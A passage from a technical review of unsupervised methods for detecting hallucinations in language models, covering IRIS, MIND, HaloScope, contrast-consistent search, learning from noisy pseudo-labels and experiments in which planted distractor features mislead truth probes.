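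The probe learns something beyond the model's verdict. In one case, the model correctly reasoned that a giant anteater walks on its front legs and claws but then answered FALSE, and the probe classified the statement correctly. IRIS's advantage over the model's stated confidence was largest, at 12 points, for the smallest model tested, which has half a billion parameters.

IRIS also needs little data. It reached 84.6% on True-False with 32 unlabelled statements, and 86.3% with 32 statements that the model had written, half meant to be true and half meant to be false. One of those meant to be false was that Google's motto is "Don't be evil", which was Google's motto for years.

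However, the pseudo-labels depend heavily on the wording of the request. Srey and colleagues added a remark that the answer was probably false and, in a separate test, gave examples whose answer was always "False". In the verification prompt, these changes lowered accuracy only to 88.9% and 87.9%. In the confidence prompt, they pushed all the stated probabilities to zero, which left nothing to train on. Poorly worded requests about maths problems had a similar effect.

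A verdict too weak to label single answers can still be strong enough to name clusters found in some other way. Suppose the verdict has an AUROC of only 0.6, and a clustering splits 512 answers into equal halves that agree with the true labels for 70% of the answers. Averaging the verdicts over each half and calling the less confident half "hallucinated" would pick the wrong half only about 5% of the time, if the verdict's errors are unrelated to the clustering's.

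### The objection from confident errors

Chen and colleagues argue that most ways of measuring a model's uncertainty, including asking it about its own answer, measure whether the model is consistent with itself. A model that has firmly learned a falsehood will keep generating it, along with arguments for it and high stated confidence. These methods would then classify the falsehood as true, and users are most likely to believe errors of this kind. The argument applies to IRIS's pseudo-labels, since a confident error gets a label near 1, but not to probes trained on true labels, such as SAPLMA.

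Consistency-based detectors often get good AUROCs, but Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't show consistency works well enough in practice, because easy cases dominate the average. They say models are often visibly unsure when they are wrong, so a detector can score well on those cases while missing every confident error. They would rather measure how many errors a detector catches when it is allowed almost no false alarms.

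Confident errors seem to be common. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that in one setting about 20% of a Mistral model's hallucinations passed the threshold for certainty. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 0.95. Among these, agreement between repeated samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of just 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model.

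But the same experiment suggests that confident errors can be detected to some extent. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, scored 0.686 and 0.732 on the same answers. So the objection applies most strongly to repeated sampling, and doesn't rule out useful information about confident mistakes in the model's internals.

Chen and colleagues also compared the 10% of answers that each method rated most uncertain. For semantic entropy and the model's own verdict, the answers on both lists made up 8.0% of the answers on either list. Two random lists would give about 5%. This evidence is harder to interpret because it gives good reason to distrust the scores but fits poorly with the claim that all these methods measure the same thing.

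Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination. Of these, 23 said that hallucination detection and uncertainty estimation should be kept separate, but only four said their own work did so.

The most direct test is in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026). Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept one correct and one incorrect answer where both existed, and asked the model whether each was correct. The test compares correct answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A direction should rank the correct answers higher if it tracks truth, and the wrong ones higher if it tracks the model's opinion.

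Lu used true labels to compute the direction from the average hidden state of wrong answers to that of correct ones, on either maths problems or questions about film actors. When tested on the other subject, this direction ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher for all four models, whichever subject it was computed on, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. So even a probe trained on true labels can end up tracking the model's opinion, since the two usually agree in the training data. IRIS trains on the opinion itself, so it lacks even the occasional correction that true labels provide when the model is wrong.

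Lu then tried to separate the two signals by estimating a direction for correctness that balanced out the model's opinion. On the conflicting cases from the other subject, this direction scored between 0.167 and 0.441 at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The detector was reversed in these cases, and the lowest score would have been 0.833 if someone had known to flip the direction.

Lu selected questions on which the models gave both right and wrong answers and judged them confidently, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. For easy facts, which models rarely misjudge, a model's verdict may still be a good label.

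### MIND: comparing the model with a source text

Su and colleagues get their labels from Wikipedia instead. Their method, MIND, works as follows:

1. Cut a Wikipedia article just before a randomly chosen named entity, such as a person or place, somewhere after the first sentence.
2. Have the model continue the text to the end of the sentence, and save its hidden states.
3. Label the continuation "truthful" if it starts with the entity that the article has at that point. Label it "hallucinated" if that entity appears nowhere in it.
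4. Train a small network on the last token's hidden state at the last layer and these labels.

Suppose an article reads "Riyadh is the capital of Saudi Arabia", and MIND cuts it before "Saudi Arabia". MIND labels the model's continuation "truthful" if the model writes "Saudi Arabia" and "hallucinated" if it writes "Yemen". Because each label comes from the source text, MIND doesn't have to work out which group is the truthful one, and it still labels a confident error "hallucinated".

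MIND can mislabel a true continuation as a hallucination, because a text can continue truthfully in many ways. In an example from Srey and colleagues, the model was given part of a Wikipedia sentence about Marie Curie and continued that she was the first woman to win a Davy Medal. They treat this as true, but MIND labelled it a hallucination because the article named something else at that point. MIND can also label a false continuation as truthful. If the model wrote "Saudi Arabia, which borders Turkey", the continuation would count as truthful because it starts with the right entity.

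MIND's network was about 72% accurate on its own automatic labels. Su and colleagues then tested it on HELM, which has human labels. They report an "AUC" without specifying the curve. It is probably not the AUROC used here, because a baseline whose scores had almost no correlation with the labels (−0.03) still got 0.70. The correlations are easier to interpret. MIND's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.43 to 0.52 across the six models, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for the best version of SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled responses. MIND added about 3% to the time needed to generate a response, while SelfCheckGPT took ten times as long as generating the response.

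These results look far better than MIND's 50.7% to 54.1% accuracy in the IRIS comparison, which used MIND outside its intended setting. MIND is meant to use hidden states from the model that generated the text, recorded during generation. Srey and colleagues assumed no access to the original models, so they ran the finished statements through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many of these statements were also isolated facts written from a table, very unlike the continuations MIND trains on.

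A related experiment suggests that such mismatches make detectors worse. When Su and colleagues trained the detector for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on text written by OPT-6.7B, its correlation with the human labels fell from 0.49 to 0.24. Accuracy can also understate how useful a classifier is on new data, because its cut-off may be wrong even if its ranking is still useful.

Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, report better results for MIND on question answering. With a LLaMA-3.1 model, MIND had an AUROC of 0.675 on TruthfulQA and 0.747 on TriviaQA, but only 0.540 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. Training on Wikipedia continuations seems to transfer to some kinds of question but not others.

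Li and colleagues' own method needs no source text. They prompt a strong model to write a truthful and a hallucinated answer to each question, filter the results, and label each answer by the instruction that produced it. A new answer's score depends on whether its hidden state is closer to the truthful or the hallucinated examples. The method scored 0.732 on TruthfulQA and 0.802 on TriviaQA. Nobody checks the "truthful" answers, so the labels' accuracy depends on what the strong model knows. Falsehoods written on request may also differ from accidental ones, as Lee and colleagues' pilot suggested, although the scores here imply that the problem is not always so severe.

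## Training the classifier on imperfect labels

Step 4 trains a classifier on pseudo-labels, some of which are wrong. The classifier can end up much more accurate than its labels if the errors are random. But clustering produces errors that follow a pattern in the hidden states, and the classifier tends to learn that pattern too.

### Random errors

Suppose that a fraction α of the answers labelled "hallucinated" are really truthful, and a fraction β of those labelled "truthful" are really hallucinated. Suppose also that the misplaced answers are a random sample of their true class, so a misplaced truthful answer looks like any other truthful answer. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that any detector then satisfies

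AUROC on pseudo-labels = (1 − α − β) × AUROC on true labels + (α + β)/2.

Their proof goes through average error rates, but counting pairs gives the same result. Let A be the AUROC on true labels, and draw one answer at random from each pseudo-labelled group. There are four possibilities:

| Answer from the "hallucinated" group | Answer from the "truthful" group | Probability | Chance that the detector finds the first more suspect |
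|---|---|---|---|
| hallucinated | truthful | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
| truthful | hallucinated | αβ | 1 − A |
| hallucinated | hallucinated | (1 − α)β | 1/2 |
| truthful | truthful | α(1 − β) | 1/2 |

Multiplying the last two columns in each row and adding the products gives the AUROC on pseudo-labels. The coefficient of A is (1 − α)(1 − β) − αβ = 1 − α − β, and the remaining terms add up to (α + β)/2.

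With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, a detector whose true AUROC is 0.85 scores 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.25 = 0.675 on the pseudo-labels. Even a perfect detector would score only 0.75. If the two groups are equally large, the pseudo-labels are correct for 75% of the answers and have an AUROC of about 0.75 when used as a detector. The trained detector's true AUROC is therefore about 0.10 higher than that of the labels it was trained on, despite its low score on them.

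Training can find such a detector without knowing α or β because, as long as α + β is below 1, a higher AUROC on the pseudo-labels always means a higher AUROC on the true labels. When α + β = 1, both groups contain the same mix of hallucinated and truthful outputs, so the classifier has nothing to learn. Above 1, the pseudo-labels are reversed, and the group labeled as hallucinations contains the smaller share of them.

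Because of the label errors, the classifier needs more answers to learn from. The line between the averages of the two pseudo-labelled groups has the same direction as the line between the averages of false and true answers, but is only (1 − α − β) times as long. In the example, this halves the distance, so estimating the direction equally well takes roughly four times as many answers.

In *HaluNet*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped some of the training labels for a detector that combines hidden states with token probabilities. The answers came from Llama-3-8B, which answered SQuAD's reading-comprehension questions without seeing the passages. AUROC was 0.827 with no flips, 0.818 with 5%, 0.824 with 10%, 0.819 with 20% and 0.791 with 30%. Flipping up to a fifth of the labels seems to do almost no harm here. The original labels came from a language model, so they already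 contained some errors before the flipping.

### Why errors from clustering aren't random

The vector that the classifier later sees fully determines its k-means label. Every answer in the "hallucinated" cluster gets that label, including the truthful ones, so every labeling error is predictable from the vector and whether the answer is truthful.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analyse label errors that depend on the example. Let η(x) be the probability that an answer with vector x is hallucinated. Let ρ_hal(x) and ρ_true(x) be the chances that a hallucinated and a truthful answer at x get the wrong label. The probability of seeing the label "hallucinated" at x is then

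(1 − ρ_hal(x)) η(x) + ρ_true(x) (1 − η(x)).

Their results require ρ_hal(x) + ρ_true(x) to be below 1 at every x. If the sum is 1, η(x) cancels out and the expression reduces to ρ_true(x), so the label no longer depends on whether the answer is true. For cluster labels, the sum is 1 at every x, because ρ_true is 1 and ρ_hal is 0 in the "hallucinated" cluster, and the values are reversed in the other cluster.

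A linear classifier can also reproduce the boundary of two-cluster k-means exactly. In the Jeddah example, the boundary was 2x₁ + x₂ = 5, so a probe with weights (2, 1) and constant −5 reproduces every pseudo-label, right or wrong. A simpler classifier that assigns each answer to the group with the nearer average has the same boundary, because the group averages are the cluster centres. Training on more answers labelled by the same clustering only makes the classifier match that boundary more closely.

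Step 4 adds nothing, because k-means already supplies a graded score, the distance of each answer from the boundary. Such scores are more useful than the bare labels. For example, if truthful and hallucinated answers are 1.5 standard deviations apart and the boundary lies halfway between them, the labels are right for 77% of the answers, while ranking by distance from the boundary gives an AUROC of 0.86.

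The real damage comes when the boundary faces the wrong way. Keep the gap of 1.5 standard deviations, with equal noise in all directions and equal numbers of true and false answers. Now suppose that something has turned the boundary, so that the direction it separates along is 60° from the truth direction. Such labels are right for 65% of the answers. Here is what a linear classifier would achieve with unlimited data, compared with random errors at the same rate:

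| Source of the errors | Correct labels | AUROC on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| random flips | 65% | 0.86 |
| boundary turned by 60° | 65% | 0.70 |

Cluster agreement alone therefore doesn't tell us how good the classifier can get.

The classifier's score on held-out pseudo-labels doesn't measure how accurate those labels are, either. With random errors in 35% of each group, no detector could score above 0.65 on them. If the errors instead come from a turned boundary, a classifier that copies that boundary would score close to 1. A near-perfect score means that the labels are easy to predict from the vectors, but many of them could still be false.

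### How much worse are patterned errors in practice?

The clearest evidence that patterned errors do more harm than random ones comes from an older text-classification study. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a small language model, to sort news articles by topic. On an English dataset with four topics, they replaced 70% of the training labels with random wrong ones, and accuracy dropped by only about 10%. The correct label was still the most common one for each topic, at 30% against about 23% for each wrong label, which helps explain the small drop.

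In a dataset in Hausa, a West African language, the labels came from word lists. For example, one rule labeled an article "Africa" if it mentioned an African country or capital. About half of the dataset's labels were wrong, and training on them reduced performance by up to 35% compared with training on correct labels.

Zhu and colleagues traced the difference to how BERT learned the wrong labels. With random errors, BERT fitted the correct labels first, so its training loss on each article identified the wrong labels with an AUROC above 0.9. With word-list errors, the loss identified them much less well because BERT fitted right and wrong labels at similar rates. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the Hausa dataset had 2,045 training articles and the English one had 108,000, and errors average out less in a small dataset.

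The evidence is weaker for hallucination detectors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers based on reference texts, each labeled by several people. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct as a detector on these labels and on four noisier versions, then tested it on clean labels. F1, their main measure, combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags.

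| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| from a language model acting as judge | 0.643 | 0.701 |
| from annotators who disagreed with the final label | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| individual dissenting labels, chosen at random | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| random flips | 0.631 | 0.732 |

According to the paper's introduction, label errors that depend on the example significantly hinder detection, unlike random errors. The results don't really support this. Random flips gave the lowest F1 but also the highest accuracy, slightly above clean labels, and the results section reports no significant difference between the two kinds of error.

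The noise may not be equal, either. The paper gives a noise level of 15% for all four versions, but also reports that the judge was right 74.9% of the time, which would mean about 25% of its labels were wrong.

A difference would be hard to see at 15% anyway, because randomly flipping 20% of the labels did little harm in Tong and colleagues' experiment. Human annotators' mistakes are also much harder to predict from a hidden state than cluster labels are. So TRIVIA+ shows that imperfect labels lower a fine-tuned detector's F1 by about 0.02 to 0.03, but we can't infer much from it about training on clusters.

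Its results on noisy *test* labels are more striking. One detector, which used the judge's prompt plus three examples, had an F1 of 0.692 on clean test labels, 0.613 after random flips, and 0.929 when scored against the judge's own labels. Random label errors make a detector look worse than it is, as the formula predicts, but errors that the detector shares make it look much better.

### Training on features that the labels don't depend on

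A classifier can still improve on cluster labels if it uses information that the clustering did not. Suppose true and false answers differ by an average of 1.5 standard deviations on each of two features, and the noise in the two features is independent. Clustering on the first feature labels 77% of the answers correctly. The errors come from noise in that feature, so they are random with respect to the second. A classifier trained on the second feature alone can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.86, and combining both features gives 0.93.

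The difficulty is finding a second feature whose noise is independent of the first's. Another layer of the same model is the easiest choice but probably a poor one. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers share most of their content, including whatever caused the clustering errors.

Taking the labels from what the model writes may work better. IRIS, the detector from *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, takes the hidden states from the model's reasoned verdict and uses the probability that the model states, based on the same reasoning, as the pseudo-label. Some errors in the stated probability will be unrelated to the hidden state, and the classifier can average these out. It can't average out a false belief that shapes the reasoning, because that affects both the hidden state and the probability.

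A classifier given both features may rely entirely on the one that produced the labels, because that feature predicts them perfectly. Brief training, a small network or a penalty on large weights can discourage this, but they don't guarantee that the classifier will use anything better.

### HaloScope's classifier compared with its raw score

HaloScope labels answers by ζ, their distance from the average, and then trains a network on those labels. Du and colleagues also tried using ζ directly as the detector, but the trained network did better on all four datasets with LLaMA-2-7B-chat. They attribute this to the unlabelled training data and the network's better generalisation, but that doesn't explain how the network could outperform a score that fully determines its labels.

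Du and colleagues' tests with pseudo-labels from other detectors give an idea of what the training step adds:

| Source of the pseudo-labels | TruthfulQA, raw score | TruthfulQA, trained | TydiQA-GP, raw score | TydiQA-GP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.660 | 0.739 | 0.771 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.530 | 0.574 | 0.488 | 0.525 |
| retrained contrast-pair probe | 0.680 | 0.691 | 0.804 | 0.828 |

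Training helped in all six cases. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT gained 0.03 to 0.04. They compare repeated samples and don't use the hidden state that the network takes as input, so some of their errors should be random with respect to that input. The contrast-pair probe, which does use hidden states, gained 0.01 to 0.02. This is expected, but the differences are small compared with the noise on TruthfulQA, and tuning on the 100 labelled validation pairs may have helped the trained versions.

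For HaloScope's own labels, part of the explanation may be that the network trains very little. Du and colleagues used 50 passes through the data in batches of 512. TruthfulQA has 512 unlabelled answers, so each pass is a single update and the network gets only 50. It has enough units to copy HaloScope's curved boundary fairly closely, but in 50 updates it more likely learns a simpler rule that roughly fits the labels.

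A simpler classifier, one that can draw only a single flat boundary, could work better. In the earlier example with a gap of 1.5 standard deviations and 30% hallucinated answers, squaring lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.62 because it treats both sides of the average alike. If HaloScope flagged the most distant 10% of answers in that example, about 57% of them would lie on the hallucinated side. A classifier with one flat boundary would therefore tend to give answers on that side higher hallucination scores, recovering the information that squaring removed.

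However, 57% is a narrow majority, so with only about 50 flagged answers the classifier could easily favour the wrong side. Rejecting that setting would then require the labelled validation pairs.

The network also takes all 4,096 coordinates as input, while ζ uses at most ten components. If truth affects some of the other directions, these could serve as the second feature described above. Training the network only on the directions that ζ leaves out would test this. If it still beat the raw score, this explanation would look much stronger. Du and colleagues didn't run this test, so the cause of the improvement remains unclear.

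### Dropping doubtful labels

The simplest remedy is to train only on answers whose pseudo-labels seem reliable. After k-means, these might be the answers farthest from the boundary. If the class means are 1.5 standard deviations apart and the boundary is correctly oriented, keeping only the farthest half of the answers raises the share of correct labels from 77% to 90%.

When the boundary is turned by 60°, the same filter raises label accuracy from 65% to 73%. But the remaining answers are still split by the turned boundary, so a linear classifier learns much the same direction as before. Filtering removes answers that noise has pushed across the boundary, but it does little to correct a boundary that is in the wrong place.

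This approach also requires choosing what share of answers to keep. Wang, Jia and colleagues set this share separately for each of their image datasets, which would be hard to do well without some labels.

One can also filter examples by how much the classifier's predictions differ from their labels, as *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* does with its unlabelled answers. Zhu and colleagues' loss measurements suggest that this catches random errors far better than systematic ones. If the classifier can reproduce the cluster boundary, its predictions will match nearly every wrong label.

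Filtering also removes the borderline answers, so the classifier is not trained on the cases where a user would need it most.

### Soft labels and bootstrapping

If ỹ is a soft label between 0 and 1 and ŷ is the classifier's prediction, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy

−[ỹ log ŷ + (1 − ỹ) log(1 − ŷ)],

which is lowest when ŷ = ỹ. For a logistic probe, the pull on the prediction is proportional to ỹ − ŷ. The earlier Gaussian mixture gave one answer a membership of 0.97 and another 0.60. Starting from a prediction of 0.5, the first exerts a pull of 0.47 and the second only 0.10, while hard labels would give both a pull of 0.5. Soft labels thus reduce the influence of answers the grouping was unsure about. A confidently wrong label keeps nearly all of its influence.

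IRIS adds soft bootstrapping, which replaces the pseudo-label with a blend of itself and the classifier's current prediction:

t = βỹ + (1 − β)ŷ.

Here β is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the error rate above. With β = 0.7, a pseudo-label of 0.1 and a prediction of 0.8 give a target of 0.31. This is meant to let a classifier that has already learned something useful partly correct for a bad label.

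The effect of bootstrapping depends on whether the program treats t as a fixed number during each update. If it does, the pull under ordinary cross-entropy becomes t − ŷ = β(ỹ − ŷ). This is the original pull multiplied by β for every answer, so bootstrapping only slows training. If the update also accounts for the prediction inside t, the loss gains a term that rewards confident predictions. This term can help a classifier that is mostly right, but it also makes the classifier more confident in its mistakes.

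### Symmetric cross-entropy

IRIS combines the ordinary loss with a reversed version in which the target and the prediction swap places:

loss = −[t log ŷ + (1 − t) log(1 − ŷ)] − φ[ŷ log t + (1 − ŷ) log(1 − t)],

where φ sets the weight of the reversed term. The ordinary term grows without limit as the classifier becomes surer that a label is wrong. For a target of 0.9, it is 4.1 at a prediction of 0.01 and 8.3 at 0.0001. The reversed term is 2.28 and 2.30 at the same two predictions, so a few bad labels can't dominate it.

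For any prediction, the reversed term's values for a target t and the opposite target 1 − t add up to the same constant. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan show that losses with this property lead to the same best classifier with or without label errors, even if the error rate varies from example to example, provided that at every x, true and false answers are equally likely to be mislabelled, with a probability below 1/2. Cluster labels violate this condition at every point, and IRIS's full loss also includes the ordinary term, which lacks the property. Symmetric cross-entropy should therefore help most with scattered errors, such as an occasional slip in the model's stated confidence.

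Zhu and colleagues tried several methods for handling noisy labels, and their results give some reason to expect little from such remedies. They gave two of the methods the true error rates, but the best method still gained less than 4% over plain training with random errors and less than 1.5% with errors from word-list labeling. Stopping training early mattered more. Plain BERT did well if training stopped when accuracy peaked on a validation set, even one with noisy labels.

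Noisy labels can be used for both training and validation when their errors are random, because a better detector also scores better on them. But if the validation labels come from clustering, validation accuracy would keep rising as the classifier learned the clustering's mistakes, so it wouldn't show when to stop training.

### Repeated self-training

In self-training, the classifier's predictions become the pseudo-labels for the next round. If the first classifier has averaged out some of the random errors in its labels, the second trains on cleaner labels and may improve further.

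K-means already works much like this, since it relabels the answers until the labels stop changing. If a linear classifier learns the same boundary as k-means, another round of relabelling with it returns the same labels.

A more flexible classifier, or one trained only on confident answers, may move the boundary, but without true labels we can't tell whether the new boundary is more accurate. Each round of training can also make the classifier more confident, so agreement between rounds is poor evidence that the labels are right.

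Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025) try to limit this problem in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*. They start from a language model's labels and repeatedly refine them using two unlabelled sets with different shares of positive examples. Their method outperformed the model's initial labels on tasks such as classifying patents and protein structures, but they don't report testing it on hallucinations.

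This type of learning assumes that the two sets differ only in their proportions of positive and negative examples. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) states that positive examples must have the same distribution in both sets, and so must negative ones. Two clusters don't satisfy this condition, because the clustering puts truthful answers with different hidden states into different sets. Two question datasets with different hallucination rates, such as TriviaQA and HotpotQA, wouldn't satisfy it either, because their questions also differ. The classifier could learn to tell the datasets apart instead of detecting hallucinations.

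A few human checks can add information that repeated training lacks. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), which trains probes on automatic labels from a heuristic and a language-model judge, suggests having people check the cases where the two disagree. People could likewise check the answers where a clustering disagrees with the model's own judgment. If each were right for 70% of the answers and their errors were independent, they would disagree on 42%, or about 215 of 512 answers. Correcting all of those labels would leave errors only in the 9% of answers that both methods got wrong. That share would be larger if the two methods tended to make the same errors.

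## When the groups follow something other than truth

Clusters can be stable and well separated but reflect a property other than truth. A classifier trained on them then learns to detect that property, and the mistake can't be detected from the unlabelled answers. Most of the evidence for this failure comes from contrast pairs, which should be less prone to it than plain clustering because subtracting one text's hidden state from the other's removes most of what the two texts share.

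### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues' main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. They argue that few features inside a language model other than truth are likely to have this consistency, so a probe that looks for it should find truth.

After the usual centring, CCS trains a probe that outputs a probability of being true for each text, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. The loss for one question has two parts:

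consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second part gets smaller as the lower of the two probabilities approaches 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The final estimate that "Yes" is correct is (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)/2, which is 0.85 in the first example.

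One experiment suggests that CCS does more than copy the model's output. Burns and colleagues began each prompt with several questions that had been answered incorrectly. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, the models behaved much the same when the added answers were correct, so the extra text may have confused UnifiedQA rather than misled it.

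### Any yes/no feature can reach the lowest loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss can't single out truth. Take any yes/no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has more than ten words. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and consider the probe with

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. No probe can have a lower loss. The final estimate is (h + 1 − (1 − h))/2 = h, so this probe labels every long question "Yes" and every short one "No".

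A second theorem covers probes whose probabilities lie between 0 and 1. For any trained probe and any set of questions, replacing each probability p for those questions with 1 − p reverses the answers without changing the consistency loss. For example, the pair (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.2, 0.7), which switches the answer from "Yes" to "No" but leaves the loss at 0.01. The confidence loss also stays the same if it treats probabilities near 1 like those near 0. Farquhar and colleagues made this correction because the original version favours low probabilities for no good reason. Choosing which questions to flip can therefore make any probe give any desired set of answers at the same loss.

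Neither theorem shows that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. With 600 contrast pairs and 4,096 weights, a linear probe can in general fit almost any yes/no labelling of its training questions, but an arbitrary labelling wouldn't carry over to new ones. CCS often carries over to new questions and even new datasets, so it must be finding something real in the hidden states. What it finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and the loss doesn't guarantee that it will be truth.

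### Why the most prominent feature tends to win

Laurito and colleagues give a short derivation that links CCS to the principal-component split. Pick a direction, and let X and Y be the positions of a question's centred "Yes" and "No" states along it. The variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the states lie far from the average, which makes a probe's probabilities confident. The last term adds to the variance when the two states lie on opposite sides of the average, which makes the probabilities consistent. A direction along which the differences vary a lot therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, and the top principal component is the direction along which they vary most.

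In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets on which CCS works well. Accuracy was 87% to 100% with the full loss, 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, and 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone. On film reviews, they found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards the top few principal components. So the logical structure that motivated CCS seems to contribute less than the preference for high variance. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the principal-component split agree on more questions than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would.

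### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then planted distracting features to see whether unsupervised methods would find them. They tested CCS, k-means and the principal-component split, each with 50 random seeds. Their main results come from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and ended with the label "positive" or "negative". With these prompts, all three methods identified the reviews' sentiment well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. K-means and the principal-component split sorted the reviews by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

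Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so any effect the word has on both equally cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But Laurito and colleagues explain that the word can also change how the model represents the label before it, and this effect doesn't cancel. Suppose the difference between the "positive" and "negative" versions is d_B on average when "Banana" follows and d_S when "Shed" follows. Subtracting the overall average leaves (d_B − d_S)/2 in the half of the pairs that end in "Banana" and the negative of that in the half that end in "Shed". If this is larger than the difference due to sentiment, the pairs are grouped by word instead of by sentiment.

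The result varied by model and dataset. When the task was to choose a text's topic, the correct choice was more prominent than the added word in Chinchilla's hidden states, so k-means and the principal-component split still did well. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was also less affected by the added word, though some CCS probes still learned it.

The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. This effect appeared in Chinchilla after one mention of the opinion, but in T5-FLAN-XXL only after several.

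This shows that the methods missed the sentiment, but it doesn't prove that they found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the label at the end repeats the word after "Alice thinks it is". Exactly one of the two texts in each pair repeats it, so this feature would be perfectly consistent.

In the third experiment, example answers showed that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but she never gave an opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave her wrong answer for company texts while staying accurate on other topics. K-means and the principal-component split mostly still found the right topic.

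Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this last result on three smaller models. With Mistral-7B, the principal-component split was right on every company text, and no CCS probe learned Alice's answers. The model's own accuracy on these texts had dropped from 96% to 39%, so its hidden states still separated right from wrong choices even when its output mostly followed Alice. They think model size explains the difference, since a larger model may represent a character's views more prominently. If so, detectors that work on small models could fail on larger ones.

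### Changing only the instructions

In their fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues planted no distracting feature. They asked Chinchilla whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true or false, using three versions of the prompt. The first had no further instructions. The second added instructions to read questions literally and avoid common myths, and the third presented the same instructions as given to a Professor Smith. The longer prompts gave better accuracy, especially for k-means and the principal-component split. The differences were less systematic in the other two models.

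Laurito and colleagues found TruthfulQA too noisy to draw conclusions from, so they repeated the test on CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements. With Mistral-7B, the principal-component split scored 66% with the plain prompt and 79% with each of the longer ones. A supervised probe scored 81% with all three, so the information was present each time, and the choice of prompt seems to have changed how prominent it was. Without labels, someone couldn't tell that the plain prompt was the worse choice.

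### Distractors that nobody planted

Failures also occur on ordinary data, without planted distractors. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) is more optimistic. It expects that whether a text fits the model's knowledge will usually be the most prominent difference within contrast pairs, in which case tests with planted distractors would be a poor guide to ordinary data.

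Schouten and Bloem found such a case in COPA, a dataset that asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. For example, after a man cuts in front of the speaker in a long line, the choices are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". The most prominent difference between the choices was whether the event was pleasant. Splitting them along that direction was about as accurate as guessing, while the second most prominent direction identified the sensible choice 70% of the time.

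The choice of token from which to read the hidden state can matter just as much. On statements about which country a city is in, splitting on the first principal component was 99% accurate at the answer word but 51% accurate at the full stop right after it. The second component was 97% accurate at the full stop, so truth was still easy to find there, but something else varied more.

An experiment with political statements is closer to the problem of hallucination. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each statement was factually correct. The statements had separate labels for correctness and political leaning, and were chosen so that the two were uncorrelated. Nearly every method they tried, including CCS and the principal-component split, produced labels that matched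 political leaning better than correctness.

They also added distracting features of different strengths to maths problems. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of two solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a different verb tense by less than 2. So the harm a distractor does seems to depend on how prominent it is to the model.

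### How much this matters for hallucinated answers

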